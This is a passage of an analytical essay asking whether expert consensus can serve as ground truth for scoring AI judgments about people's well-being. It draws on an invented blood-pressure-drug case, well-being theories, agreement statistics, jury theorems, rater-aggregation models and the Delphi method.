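# Can measured expert consensus serve as ground truth for evaluating AI judgments of human interest?

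## What a welfare judgment is and what a ground truth must provide

A welfare judgment is an AI system's explicit or implied judgment about what serves a person's interest. A person's interest is what is good for them, which may differ from what they ask for or prefer at the moment. A chatbot makes such a judgment whenever it recommends one course over another in matters of health, money, relationships or distress. People often ask for this kind of advice. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

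To score welfare judgments, a developer needs a ground truth, meaning the answer that counts as correct. For many questions about people's lives, nobody can look that answer up. Several AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) therefore use expert consensus, which is agreement among selected experts above a stated threshold, measured by a stated procedure. Whether expert consensus can serve as ground truth depends on what the experts agreed about, and they can agree about several different things in a single piece of advice.

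### An invented example

In an invented exchange, a 68-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has taken a beta-blocker for high blood pressure for two years, has never had a heart attack or a stroke, and is now so tired that she no longer visits her grandchildren. She asks whether she should stop the drug. The chatbot replies that she should keep taking it, because stopping would raise her risk of a stroke. It adds that the protection is worth some tiredness, and that staying healthy is the best thing she can do for her grandchildren.

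The remark about stroke risk is a factual forecast. The "fair price" is a trade-off between outcomes. The remark about her grandchildren expresses a view of what makes her life go well.

Trials provide direct evidence about the forecast. *A meta-analysis of the long-term effects of antihypertensive therapy* (Yang, Bidel and colleagues, 2026) pooled individual data from 51 randomized trials. In the first year, 3.0% of treated people had a major cardiovascular event (stroke, heart failure or ischemic heart disease), compared with 3.6% of controls, a difference of six people per thousand. Lowering systolic pressure, the upper of the two readings, by 5 mmHg cut the risk by 12% that year, and the relative benefit did not grow with longer treatment. Nearly 45% of the treated participants already had cardiovascular disease, so the risk for a woman without it would probably fall by less than six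 in a thousand.

The evidence on stopping is thinner. Floriani, Minchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deprescribing antihypertensive medications in older people*, pooled trials in which people aged 65 and over stopped or reduced these drugs. The odds of heart failure roughly tripled (odds ratio 3.16, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 6.55). For death from any cause, the odds ratio was 1.11 (0.82 to 1.50), which is compatible with either a modest benefit or a substantial harm. A practical guide, *Antihypertensive Deprescribing in Older Adults*, advises clinicians to check blood pressure four weeks after withdrawal and to watch for palpitations if the drug was a beta-blocker. So the chatbot had good reason to tell her not to stop on her own, though it should also have told her to ask her doctor about a lower dose or another drug. Larger trials could reduce the considerable uncertainty that remains.

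No trial result settles how much tiredness is worth accepting for a few fewer strokes. I.M. Matters' *Drug adverse events affect patients' choices more than benefits* (2011) describes interviews in which researchers asked 356 older people to make this kind of choice. Offered a drug that would cut their five-year risk of a heart attack from 20 in 100 to 14 in 100, 88% said they would take it. When researchers halved the benefit, 82% of those people were still willing. But when the drug caused mild fatigue, nausea or fuzzy thinking, between 48% and 69% were unwilling or unsure, and only 3% would take a drug whose side effects interfered with daily functioning. The invented woman's tiredness is that severe. Her chatbot called it an acceptable trade-off, but nearly everyone in those interviews rejected a drug with such side effects.

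Timing complicates the trade-off further, since the harms of treatment can start at once while the benefits build up slowly. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Clinical Benefit of Intensive Blood Pressure Lowering*, estimated that 100 patients aged 60 and over would need about 34 months of intensive rather than standard treatment to avoid one major event among them. A *Systematic review of clinical practice guidelines recommendations about primary cardiovascular disease prevention*, which covered 47 guidelines, found that they discussed benefits more fully than harms. A panel that works from guidelines may well adopt the same emphasis.

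The judgment also depends on a view of her life as a whole. In interviews for *General Practitioners' Decision Making about Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, some family doctors said that certain patients might prefer a shorter life and a quick death from a heart attack to a longer life that ends slowly in a nursing home. The doctors also wanted to spare older people the disability that follows a stroke. Two doctors could accept every number above and still disagree because they have different views of what makes a good life and a good end to it.

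### Theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, not just useful as a means to something else. Health is plausibly part of well-being, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry notes that it is hardly all that matters. The usual division into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions while arguing for a broader classification. The boundaries between the three theories are somewhat loose, but the theories differ enough to imply different advice for the woman.

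Hedonism identifies well-being with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. A hedonist adviser would weigh the misery of her tired days against the small chance of much greater misery after a stroke, and would probably favor changing the drug if the tiredness makes her wretched. The visits themselves don't count, only the pleasure they bring. If she had come to enjoy quiet afternoons with the radio just as much, the hedonist would see no loss and would tell her to keep taking the tablets. Robert Nozick challenged this view by imagining an experience machine that would give people any experiences they liked, for life, without their noticing. He thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because people want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them. Hedonists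 can reply that such intuitions may be mistaken, and the dispute is still unresolved.

On desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. These theories differ on which desires count. If present desires count, and she wants to be rid of the tablets today, she should stop. The standard objection describes an angry adolescent who holds a gun to his own head to spite his mother, since fulfilling his strongest present desire would plainly not be good for him. Global versions therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life. If what she wants most is never to depend on others for her care, the case for some treatment becomes stronger, even if it makes her tired. Informed versions ask what she would want if she knew all the non-evaluative facts, including the six in a thousand and the existence of other drugs. Doctors can supply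 those facts, but the answer still depends on her own desires. Informed versions also face a puzzle, which John Rawls illustrated with a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, and others take the case to show that a theory of welfare should not be based on desire.

Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Most such lists would include close family ties, so a list theorist would consider the woman worse off for losing the visits even if she had stopped missing them, and would urge her to look for a treatment that gives her energy back. Critics find this elitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, in which an item benefits a person only when it also brings pleasure or satisfies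 a desire. Another is to put autonomy on the list, so that running her own life becomes part of what is good for her. Accepting a theory of well-being also does not entitle anyone to overrule her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all paternalistic interference.

Suppose nine out of ten cardiologists mark "continue the drug" as the right answer. They may share a theory of well-being, hold different theories that give the same answer here, or have thought only about strokes. The answer key, the record of labels or criteria used for scoring, is the same in all three cases.

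### Three uses of a panel

*Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a search engine's "apparent effectiveness", which is its agreement with the evaluation, from its "actual effectiveness", which is its agreement with what people care about. The same distinction applies to AI judgments of human interest. Developers can measure the gap between the system and the evaluation exactly. The gap between the evaluation and what people care about is much harder to measure, and researchers have put far less work into it.

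The same authors define a "gold" assessor as someone who has expertise in the topic and had the need behind the question. Assessors with the expertise but without the need are "silver". By this standard, a panel of cardiologists is silver for the woman's question. She has the need but lacks the expertise for the forecast, so no single person is gold for all three parts of the advice.

What a panel can contribute depends on the use a developer makes of it, and there are three.

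A panel can serve as evidence of a fact. At a livestock show in the 1900s, hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox, and Francis Galton found that their average was 1,197 pounds when the true weight was 1,198. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, stresses that someone could put the ox on a scale. Medicine has many panels of this sort. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies in which several experts settled each patient's diagnosis because no error-free test existed. Whether a patient has heart failure does not depend on what the panel concludes. Anyone who uses a panel as evidence should therefore show that its answers tend to be right, ideally with cases where the fact later came to light. Among the studies that described what information the panel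 received, 27% gave it follow-up data, which at least brings the diagnosis closer to what happened to the patient.

A panel can also supply a convention, adopted because nothing better is available. Nociplastic pain, which neither tissue damage nor nerve damage explains, has no gold-standard test, so researchers evaluated diagnostic criteria for it by comparing them with experts' classifications. In their *Reply to Schouten et al. Comment*, they defend this as common practice where no objective standard exists, but concede that the criteria and the experts drew on overlapping concepts, which may have inflated the agreement. People who use a convention have to defend it on practical grounds, by showing that some common standard is better than none, that they stated the procedure openly, and that they would replace the standard if a better one became available. They cannot cite a high score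 against the convention as proof that the judgments are true.

Finally, a developer can let the panel define the right answer. Kucharski's example is LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark calculated as an average of estimates submitted by banks. Traders were trying to predict the output of that rule, since LIBOR had no true value apart from that average. The same thing can happen by accident. For a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments, human annotators tagged each comment with emotions, and a tag entered the final version if at least two annotators had chosen it. A model trained on such labels learns, at best, the aggregation rule. For the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", five annotators gave five different answers, and the official label became "approval", which only two of them had chosen.

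If the panel defines the answer, it makes no sense to ask whether the panel is accurate. We can only ask why these people should have the authority, which is a question about legitimacy that reliability statistics can't answer. For the woman's question, the claim that the panel defines the answer would be extraordinary, since none of the theories above implies that something is good for her because cardiologists agree that it is. John Stuart Mill did appeal to a kind of panel when he argued that some pleasures are better than others. He said that "competent judges" who had experienced both kinds would choose the higher. But he offered their choices as evidence rather than as a definition, and most cardiologists would not meet his requirement because they have not lived with her tiredness.

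The three uses are easy to confuse because the answer key does not show which one its makers intended. Published reports often give too little detail to tell. Bertens and colleagues found that 83% of the studies they reviewed left out key information about the panel's methods, and only 36% reported how the panel handled disagreements. Among studies that reported panel size, most used two or three members. In the invented case, it would be sensible to treat the experts' judgments as evidence about the forecast and perhaps to accept their trade-off as a default for patients who express no preference. This woman has told the chatbot what she is missing, so the default should carry little weight in her case.

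### Reliability, validity, stability and openness about values

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, for instance when other raters label the same items. Reliability limits how valid a measurement can be, but doesn't guarantee validity. If raters' labels vary at random, they can't track anything, but raters can also agree perfectly on the wrong thing. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) argues that researchers in educational AI rely too heavily on agreement between raters and pay too little attention to whether the labels lead to better results for students.

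A score is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly skip this question and report benchmark results as though they were the capability itself. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of validity. Where the articles defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as a typical example. A definition of "good for the user" would surely be at least as contested.

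Three kinds of validity matter most for welfare judgments:

- *Content validity* asks whether the test items and criteria cover every important aspect of the thing. A key that rewards the chatbot for warning about strokes and ignores the tiredness fails here.
- *Construct validity* is the broadest. It asks whether a score supports claims about the abstract quality in question, here the quality of judgments about a person's interest.
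- *Predictive validity* asks whether the score forecasts outcomes that it ought to forecast. People who follow the advice of higher-scoring systems should, on the whole, end up better off.

Agreement between two panels is weaker support than it looks, because both may track the same irrelevant feature. Thomas and Craswell's team note that a search relevance score can match users' clicks simply because both depend on key words in a page's title. They also recall that several teams concluded from early web-search evaluations that hyperlink data did not help. It helps a great deal, but the test tasks did not resemble real use of the web.

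Stability means that the answer key would stay the same with another panel or at a later date. Blood-pressure targets for older people show how much a key can depend on the panel. As Chen and colleagues recount, a 2017 guideline from two American cardiology bodies set the target below 130/80 for most adults aged 65 and over, while American associations of internists and family doctors recommended a systolic pressure below 150 from the age of 60. European societies chose 130 to 139 in 2018. A 68-year-old woman with a systolic reading of 145 meets the internists' and family doctors' target but misses the other two.

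Openness about values means that the makers of an answer key state where it depends on a value judgment. They don't need to do this for "this drug lowers stroke risk", but they do for "this habit harms well-being", which is a mixed claim because at least one of its terms assumes a view of what is good.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of items to which raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label is very common. Suppose two doctors each judge 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or harmful (the numbers are invented):

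| | Doctor B: acceptable | Doctor B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: acceptable | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Doctor A: harmful | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers, which sounds excellent. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. As *Beyond kappa* sets out, one takes the observed agreement *p*ₒ and the agreement *p*ₑ expected if the raters' labels were unrelated, each rater keeping the same overall rates:

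κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₑ = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each doctor had called half the answers harmful and they had still agreed on 92% of them, kappa would have been 0.84.

Statisticians disagree about whether the low figure is fair. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces the effect to cases where one outcome dominates, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives an example where kappa is negative despite high raw agreement. The doctors may agree on "acceptable" so often because most answers are acceptable and they can tell. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that kappa gives no credit for that. Kappa also models guessing unrealistically. Other corrections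 give very different results. For the table above, Brennan and Prediger's version, which assumes that chance spreads labels evenly over the categories, gives 0.84, and Gwet's AC1 gives 0.91. Bean and colleagues used the Brennan–Prediger version on their own reviewers and got an average of 0.524, so even experts on validity agreed only moderately about what they were reading.

The low figure is more informative for a key meant to catch harmful advice. The doctors agreed on only one of the nine answers that at least one of them called harmful. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking agreement category by category, which would expose the problem whatever the overall coefficient.

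Krippendorff's alpha equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each doctor on a large panel sees only some of the answers. On ordered scales, it can count "safe" versus "slightly risky" as a smaller disagreement than "safe" versus "dangerous".

When raters give numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. If the variance between answers is 4 and the variance from raters and noise is 1, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Some versions give a lower value when one doctor always scores two points below the others, and some don't because the ranking is unaffected, so a reported value means little unless the version is also reported. Like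 kappa, the intraclass correlation also depends on the sample. If the same doctors score a batch of answers that are all about equally good, and are just as careful, the variance between answers might drop to 0.5 while the variance from raters and noise stays at 1. The correlation would then fall to 0.33.

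## Theory: when agreement is evidence of truth

The best-known reason to treat agreement as evidence of truth is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half. The members' errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. This happens because the share of correct votes in a large group is likely to be close to *p*, which is above one half.

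With nine experts, the majority is right when at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* experts are right. If *p* = 0.7, the sum is about 0.90, so the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time even though each expert is wrong 30% of the time. If *p* = 0.4, perhaps because the question has a tempting wrong answer, the sum is about 0.27, and with 99 such experts it drops to about 0.02. Adding experts makes the majority more accurate when *p* is above 0.5 and less accurate when it is below. The votes alone don't show which case applies, since a panel with *p* = 0.7 and a panel with *p* = 0.3 produce 5–4, 6–3 and unanimous votes at the same rates.

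*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's original conditions: equal competence, better-than-chance accuracy, independence, exactly two options, and one vote from everybody. Theorists have relaxed some of them. With more than two options, the most popular answer still converges on the truth if each voter is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. The equal competence condition is harder to relax. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the first expert alone. This is one reason to weight experts by their track record.

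The margin of a vote also affects how likely the majority is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this probability as 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ), where *p* is the probability that a single expert is right and *d* is the number of votes by which the majority leads. For *p* = 0.7, the majority is right 99.7% of the time in an 8–1 vote but only 70% of the time in a 5–4 vote, which is no better than asking one expert. An answer key that records only the winning label omits this difference.

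### Shared training and the effective size of a panel

Experts who vote in secret and never confer can still fail to be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes can correlate votes even when no voter influences another. Cardiologists, for example, read the same trials, learn the same concepts and follow many of the same guidelines. If a trial misled one of them, it probably misled others.

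An invented example shows how much this can reduce the majority's accuracy. In it, nine experts all trained on one textbook. The textbook gives the right answer to 75% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and each expert, separately, follows it 90% of the time. Each expert is then right on 70% of the questions (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), as in the calculation above. But the majority nearly always gives the textbook's answer, so it is right about 75% of the time instead of the 90% that independent experts would reach. Adding a thousand more experts trained on the same textbook would not improve on that. When all nine agree, they are wrong one time in four, whereas nine independent experts of the same ability who all agreed would be wrong about one time in 2,000.

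Separating the questions the textbook gets right from those it gets wrong makes the experts' errors independent again within each group, but it doesn't rescue the theorem. Each expert is right only 10% of the time on the questions the textbook gets wrong, so the competence condition fails there. According to *Jury Theorems*, realistic decisions almost never justify both conditions at once. *Jury Theorems* favors a weaker theorem, which requires only that voters face helpful evidence more often than equally misleading evidence. Under this theorem, a majority's accuracy still rises with group size, but only up to the probability that the shared evidence points the right way plus half the probability that it points neither way.

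The loss from shared errors can be expressed as an effective panel size, the number of independent experts who would be equally informative. Let each expert's error have variance σ² across questions, and let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The average of *n* errors contains *n* variance terms and *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is

(1/*n*²) × (*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²) = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

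An average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective panel size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 experts and *r* = 0.3, the effective size is 100/30.7, or about three. As *n* grows, the effective size approaches 1/*r*, so no panel with this correlation is worth more than 3.3 independent experts. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the formula in the same way and gives the example of a committee of a thousand with *r* = 0.1, which is worth about ten independent members. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found "remarkably low" upper bounds for sources that give numerical estimates. In the textbook example, *r* is 0.57 and the nine experts are worth 1.6.

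The formula assumes that all pairs of experts are about equally correlated. It also describes how widely the panel's average error varies, which is not quite the same as how often the majority is right. Since *r* is a correlation between errors, estimating it requires some questions with known answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine language models from seven model families is equivalent to. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer for each item was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%, while a simulated panel of independent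 judges with the same error rates was right on about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Picking a more varied panel did not solve the problem. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective size fell to 1.9, and each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Human annotators were more independent, with ten of them worth roughly four to six independent annotators by a cruder estimate. These figures can't be applied to cardiologists. The reference answers were also majority votes, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. Still, the figures show that a panel can look diverse and have very little independence.

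Researchers have a fair idea of why human experts' judgments are correlated. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modeled the correlation with five factors and found that the correlation between cues, the pieces of information judges rely on, was central. Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, add shared biases, backgrounds and experience. Yet Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, points out that most mathematical methods for combining expert judgments assume independence. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined panels whose estimates could be compared with true values and concluded that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

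### Truth, shared bias and individual error

Researchers who average ratings usually rely on a more encouraging formula. Write the intraclass correlation, which here equals the correlation between two raters, as *r* = *C*/(*C* + *E*), where *C* is the variance that all raters share and *E* is the variance peculiar to the individual rater. Averaging *k* raters leaves *C* unchanged and shrinks *E* to *E*/*k*, so the reliability of the average is *C*/(*C* + *E*/*k*). Written in terms of *r*, this is the Spearman–Brown formula:

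reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If raters' scores correlate at only 0.3, the average of nine raters' scores has a reliability of 0.79, and the average of 100 has 0.98.

With 100 raters and *r* = 0.3, Spearman–Brown gives a nearly perfect measurement, while the formula for effective panel size gives about three experts. The two results differ only by a factor of *r*, and they don't conflict because *r* means something different in each formula. Spearman–Brown uses the correlation between ratings and counts everything the raters share as signal, whereas effective panel size uses the correlation between errors and counts what they share as noise. In practice, raters share both signal and noise.

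A simple model makes this explicit. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the rating that expert *j* gives to item *i*, for instance a score for how well a chatbot's answer serves the user:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *t*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *t*ᵢ is the true value, *b*ᵢ is a bias that all the experts share on that item, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the individual expert's error. Now add any number to *t*ᵢ and subtract the same number from *b*ᵢ. Every rating stays exactly as it was. It follows that no statistic computed from the ratings, whether kappa, alpha or anything cleverer, can separate the truth from the shared bias, and recruiting more experts of the same kind doesn't help. The two invented panels below have identical agreement (bias and truth are uncorrelated in both):

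| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the truth | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of the shared bias | 0 | 3 |
| Variance of individual error | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between two experts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reliability of an average of nine | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Correlation of that average with the truth | 0.99 | 0.49 |

In Panel B a single expert's ratings correlate with the truth at 0.45. Nine experts raise that to 0.49, and an infinite number would raise it to 0.50.

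Averages of numerical guesses have the same limit. They converge on the truth only if the guesses are unbiased, a condition that *Jury Theorems* calls essential and suspicious. If a thick coat had made Galton's ox look 100 pounds heavier to everyone at the show, the crowd's average would have been about 100 pounds too high, however many people had guessed. Calculating *r* would not reveal a constant bias like this, because adding the same amount to every item does not change a correlation.

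For welfare judgments, *b* can be a shared value as easily as a shared mistake. Cardiologists who all care much more about strokes than about tiredness will closely agree in giving high scores to advice that prevents strokes. To detect a shared value or mistake, researchers need information from outside the panel. If the judgments are forecasts, researchers can compare them with outcomes. Adding a second panel with different training can show that the two groups' biases differ, but not which group is closer to the truth.

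### Inferring the answer key from agreement

Two well-known methods estimate both the answer key and how good each expert is from the experts' answers alone. They can seem to avoid the problem because neither needs a known answer to any question.

A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in 1986. Anthropologists use it to find out what a community believes when they don't know the community's answers in advance. The basic model assumes that a single answer key exists for the group, that people answer separately, and that the questions cover one topic at a similar level of difficulty. Each person knows a share *D* of the answers, called their competence, and guesses the rest without favoring any option. On true-or-false questions, two people with competences *D*₁ and *D*₂ give the same answer whenever both know it, and half the time otherwise.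 Their rate of matching is therefore

*M*₁₂ = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/2, which gives *D*₁*D*₂ = 2*M*₁₂ − 1

Three people's answers are enough to calculate each person's competence. Suppose Ann and Ben match on 74% of the questions, Ann and Cy on 70%, and Ben and Cy on 65%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Ann's competence squared is 0.48 × 0.40/0.30 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8, Ben's is 0.6 and Cy's is 0.5. Counting lucky guesses, they give the group's answer 90%, 80% and 75% of the time. The analyst gives more weight to the more competent, so if Ann answers "true" and the other two answer "false", the odds favor "false" by only 12 to 9.

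Before trusting the result, the analyst checks that one pattern of agreement dominates, since two strong patterns would suggest two subcultures with different answer keys. Later versions of the theory can estimate several keys at once. With an average competence of 0.5, a sample of only 29 people is enough to classify 95% of the questions correctly at a confidence level of 0.999. But "correctly" here means in accordance with the group's shared beliefs. This suits an anthropologist who asks which illnesses villagers consider contagious, but not a developer who wants to know which illnesses are contagious.

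The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, accounts for different kinds of error by giving each rater a table of probabilities, one for each combination of true label and chosen label. Suppose a cautious doctor flags 95% of harmful answers but also 30% of acceptable ones. When she marks an answer "harmful", the odds that it is harmful roughly triple (0.95/0.30). When she marks it "acceptable", the odds that it is acceptable rise by a factor of 14 (0.70/0.05). To estimate these tables without knowing the true labels, the analyst starts with provisional labels, typically those chosen by the majority, and calculates each rater's error rates against them. The analyst then uses those rates to revise the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

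This model assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. It must also assume that raters are mostly better than chance, because it would fit the data equally well with "harmful" and "acceptable" swapped in the true labels and every rater's error rates reversed to match.

In the textbook example, both methods would fail without any warning sign. Each of the nine experts independently follows the textbook 90% of the time, so the data look exactly as they would if the textbook were always right. Given enough questions, an analyst would recover the textbook's answers as the key and conclude that each expert is 90% accurate, when the key is actually right 75% of the time and the experts 70%. An expert who had spotted the textbook's mistakes would score as less competent than the colleagues who repeated them. If the experts shared a value instead of a mistake, the key would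 contain that value, and a doctor who gave more weight to patients' tiredness would look like a poor doctor.

Kohli's results show the same weakness on real data. On the main dataset, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than a plain majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%). Its best result came on another dataset, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Both methods help discount careless or idiosyncratic raters, but neither can correct an error that most of the panel makes.

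### How uncertain keys limit scores

Disagreement among the experts also limits what a score against their key can show. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem with a coin-toss model in *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs*, and develop the argument further in a later version, *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. Suppose the key for each question is the majority label, and a proportion *p* of experts choose that label. The model assumes that another expert with similar training would choose it with probability *p*, so that expert's expected accuracy is *p*.

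If experts agree at a rate of 0.6, a further expert who answers 100 questions has a 98% chance of matching the answer key on at least 50 of them, but only about one chance in 60,000 of matching it on at least 80. At an agreement rate of 0.9, the chance of reaching 80 is 99%. If the experts split evenly on yes-or-no questions, an expert does no better than a coin toss. A mediocre system can therefore score as well as the experts on a contested key only because the experts score badly too.

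Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists labeled each image to form the answer key, and three others served as the human comparison. When the five agreed unanimously about support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the three radiologists matched the key on 98% of images, while Google's Gemini 3, a model from late 2025, matched it on 72%. When the five split 3–2, the figures were 67% and 62%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to five. An older Gemini model seemed better than its successor on contested images and worse on unanimous ones. Some comparisons rest on very little data. The most striking, in which Gemini 3 trails far behind at detecting enlarged hearts on unanimous images, involves about six patients with the condition.

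They advise reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, above all when overall performance is below 80%, and stating how many experts labeled each item. If two doctors disagree and a third decides, the third doctor's label should count as one more opinion, not as certainty. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems judge the urgency of medical cases, takes a similar approach. Its standard accuracy score uses only cases on which the doctors largely agreed. For the contested cases, which include 61 of the 369 taken from one set of health conversations, it compares the spread of the model's answers with the spread of the doctors' answers.

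Other researchers have objected to calling this a cap by showing that a model can exceed the rate at which humans agree. Elangovan and colleagues reply that such results could be due to chance when agreement is low. That reply seems too strong, because the expected accuracy of *p* holds for a labeler who behaves like a randomly chosen expert, and a system need not. Suppose 60% of a profession favors one answer to each question. A system that always predicted the more popular answer would match the majority of a five-member panel 68% of the time and the majority of a 101-member panel about 98% of the time. An individual expert would still match the larger panel only about 60% of the time. The system would appear superhuman, although it had learned only which answers most of the profession favors.

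Separating the results also does not remove shared bias. A mistake or value that the whole panel shares is hardest to notice on unanimous items, because nobody dissents, and those are also the items on which systems are easiest to tell apart.

### Questions without an independent fact

Condorcet's theorem and its successors all presuppose a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the theorems' main metaphysical assumption in their handbook chapter, *Jury Theorems*. The forecast for the 68-year-old woman on a beta-blocker clearly meets it, since stopping the drug either raises her risk of a stroke or does not. Whether staying on the drug is worth the tiredness is less clearly a matter of fact, and philosophers have given two main kinds of answer.

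Realists about well-being think that there are facts about what is good for a patient, so a panel can be right or wrong about them and the theorems apply. The encyclopedia entry adds that one need not be a realist to use the theorems. Someone who thinks that societies construct moral facts can also use them, provided that the construction was complete before the panel voted. Either way, the panel's defender still has to show that cardiologists are right more often than wrong about such trade-offs, and that they don't share a bias. Their record on forecasts can be checked, but there is no agreed set of solved trade-offs to check their judgments against. This matters because, if cardiologists vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, enlarging the panel makes the majority more likely to be right when *p* = 0.7 but more likely to be wrong when *p* = 0.4. Desire theorists are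 in a somewhat better position, because they can ask well-informed patients what they want, but then the patients provide the evidence and the cardiologists' vote adds little.

On a procedural view, a vote has authority because it treats the people it affects fairly, whether or not it tracks any fact. On this view, enlarging the panel may make it more representative but cannot make it more accurate. The view offers little support to a panel of cardiologists, because the patients who will live with the panel's advice had no vote. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but denies that this entitles them to rule, because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are. Similarly, *Bridging Dependence* notes that AI systems trained on crowdsourced moral judgments raise questions of legitimacy where people reasonably disagree, even if pooling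 the judgments improves them.

A developer could instead ask each patient whether continuing the drug is in their own interest. Some jury theorems cover this case, where every voter judges a different fact. Under suitable assumptions, the majority tends to choose the option that is better for most voters. That option may still be bad for the woman, and a vote count doesn't reflect how much is at stake for each person. If continuing the drug helps 60 patients slightly and makes 40 miserable, "continue" wins, and a developer who used the result as an answer key would mark "continue" correct for all 100.

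## How expert panels are built and how selection shapes their answers

Jury theorems assume that voters are competent and independent. On a real panel, both qualities depend on who recruits the members, writes the questions and decides what counts as agreement. Much of medicine relies on two procedures developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

### The Delphi method

RAND researchers devised the Delphi method around 1950 to forecast political and technological developments, and from the 1980s medical researchers became its biggest users. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) lists four defining features: panelists answer anonymously, they answer more than once, they see how the others answered, and the researchers who run the panel summarize the answers statistically.

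A classical Delphi study starts with open questions so that the panelists propose the issues. The conveners turn the replies into closed questions, usually with a rating scale. Each panelist answers alone and gives reasons. The conveners then send each panelist a summary of the group's ratings and reasons, along with their own answers, which they may revise. They repeat this at least once, and most studies stop after two or three rounds.

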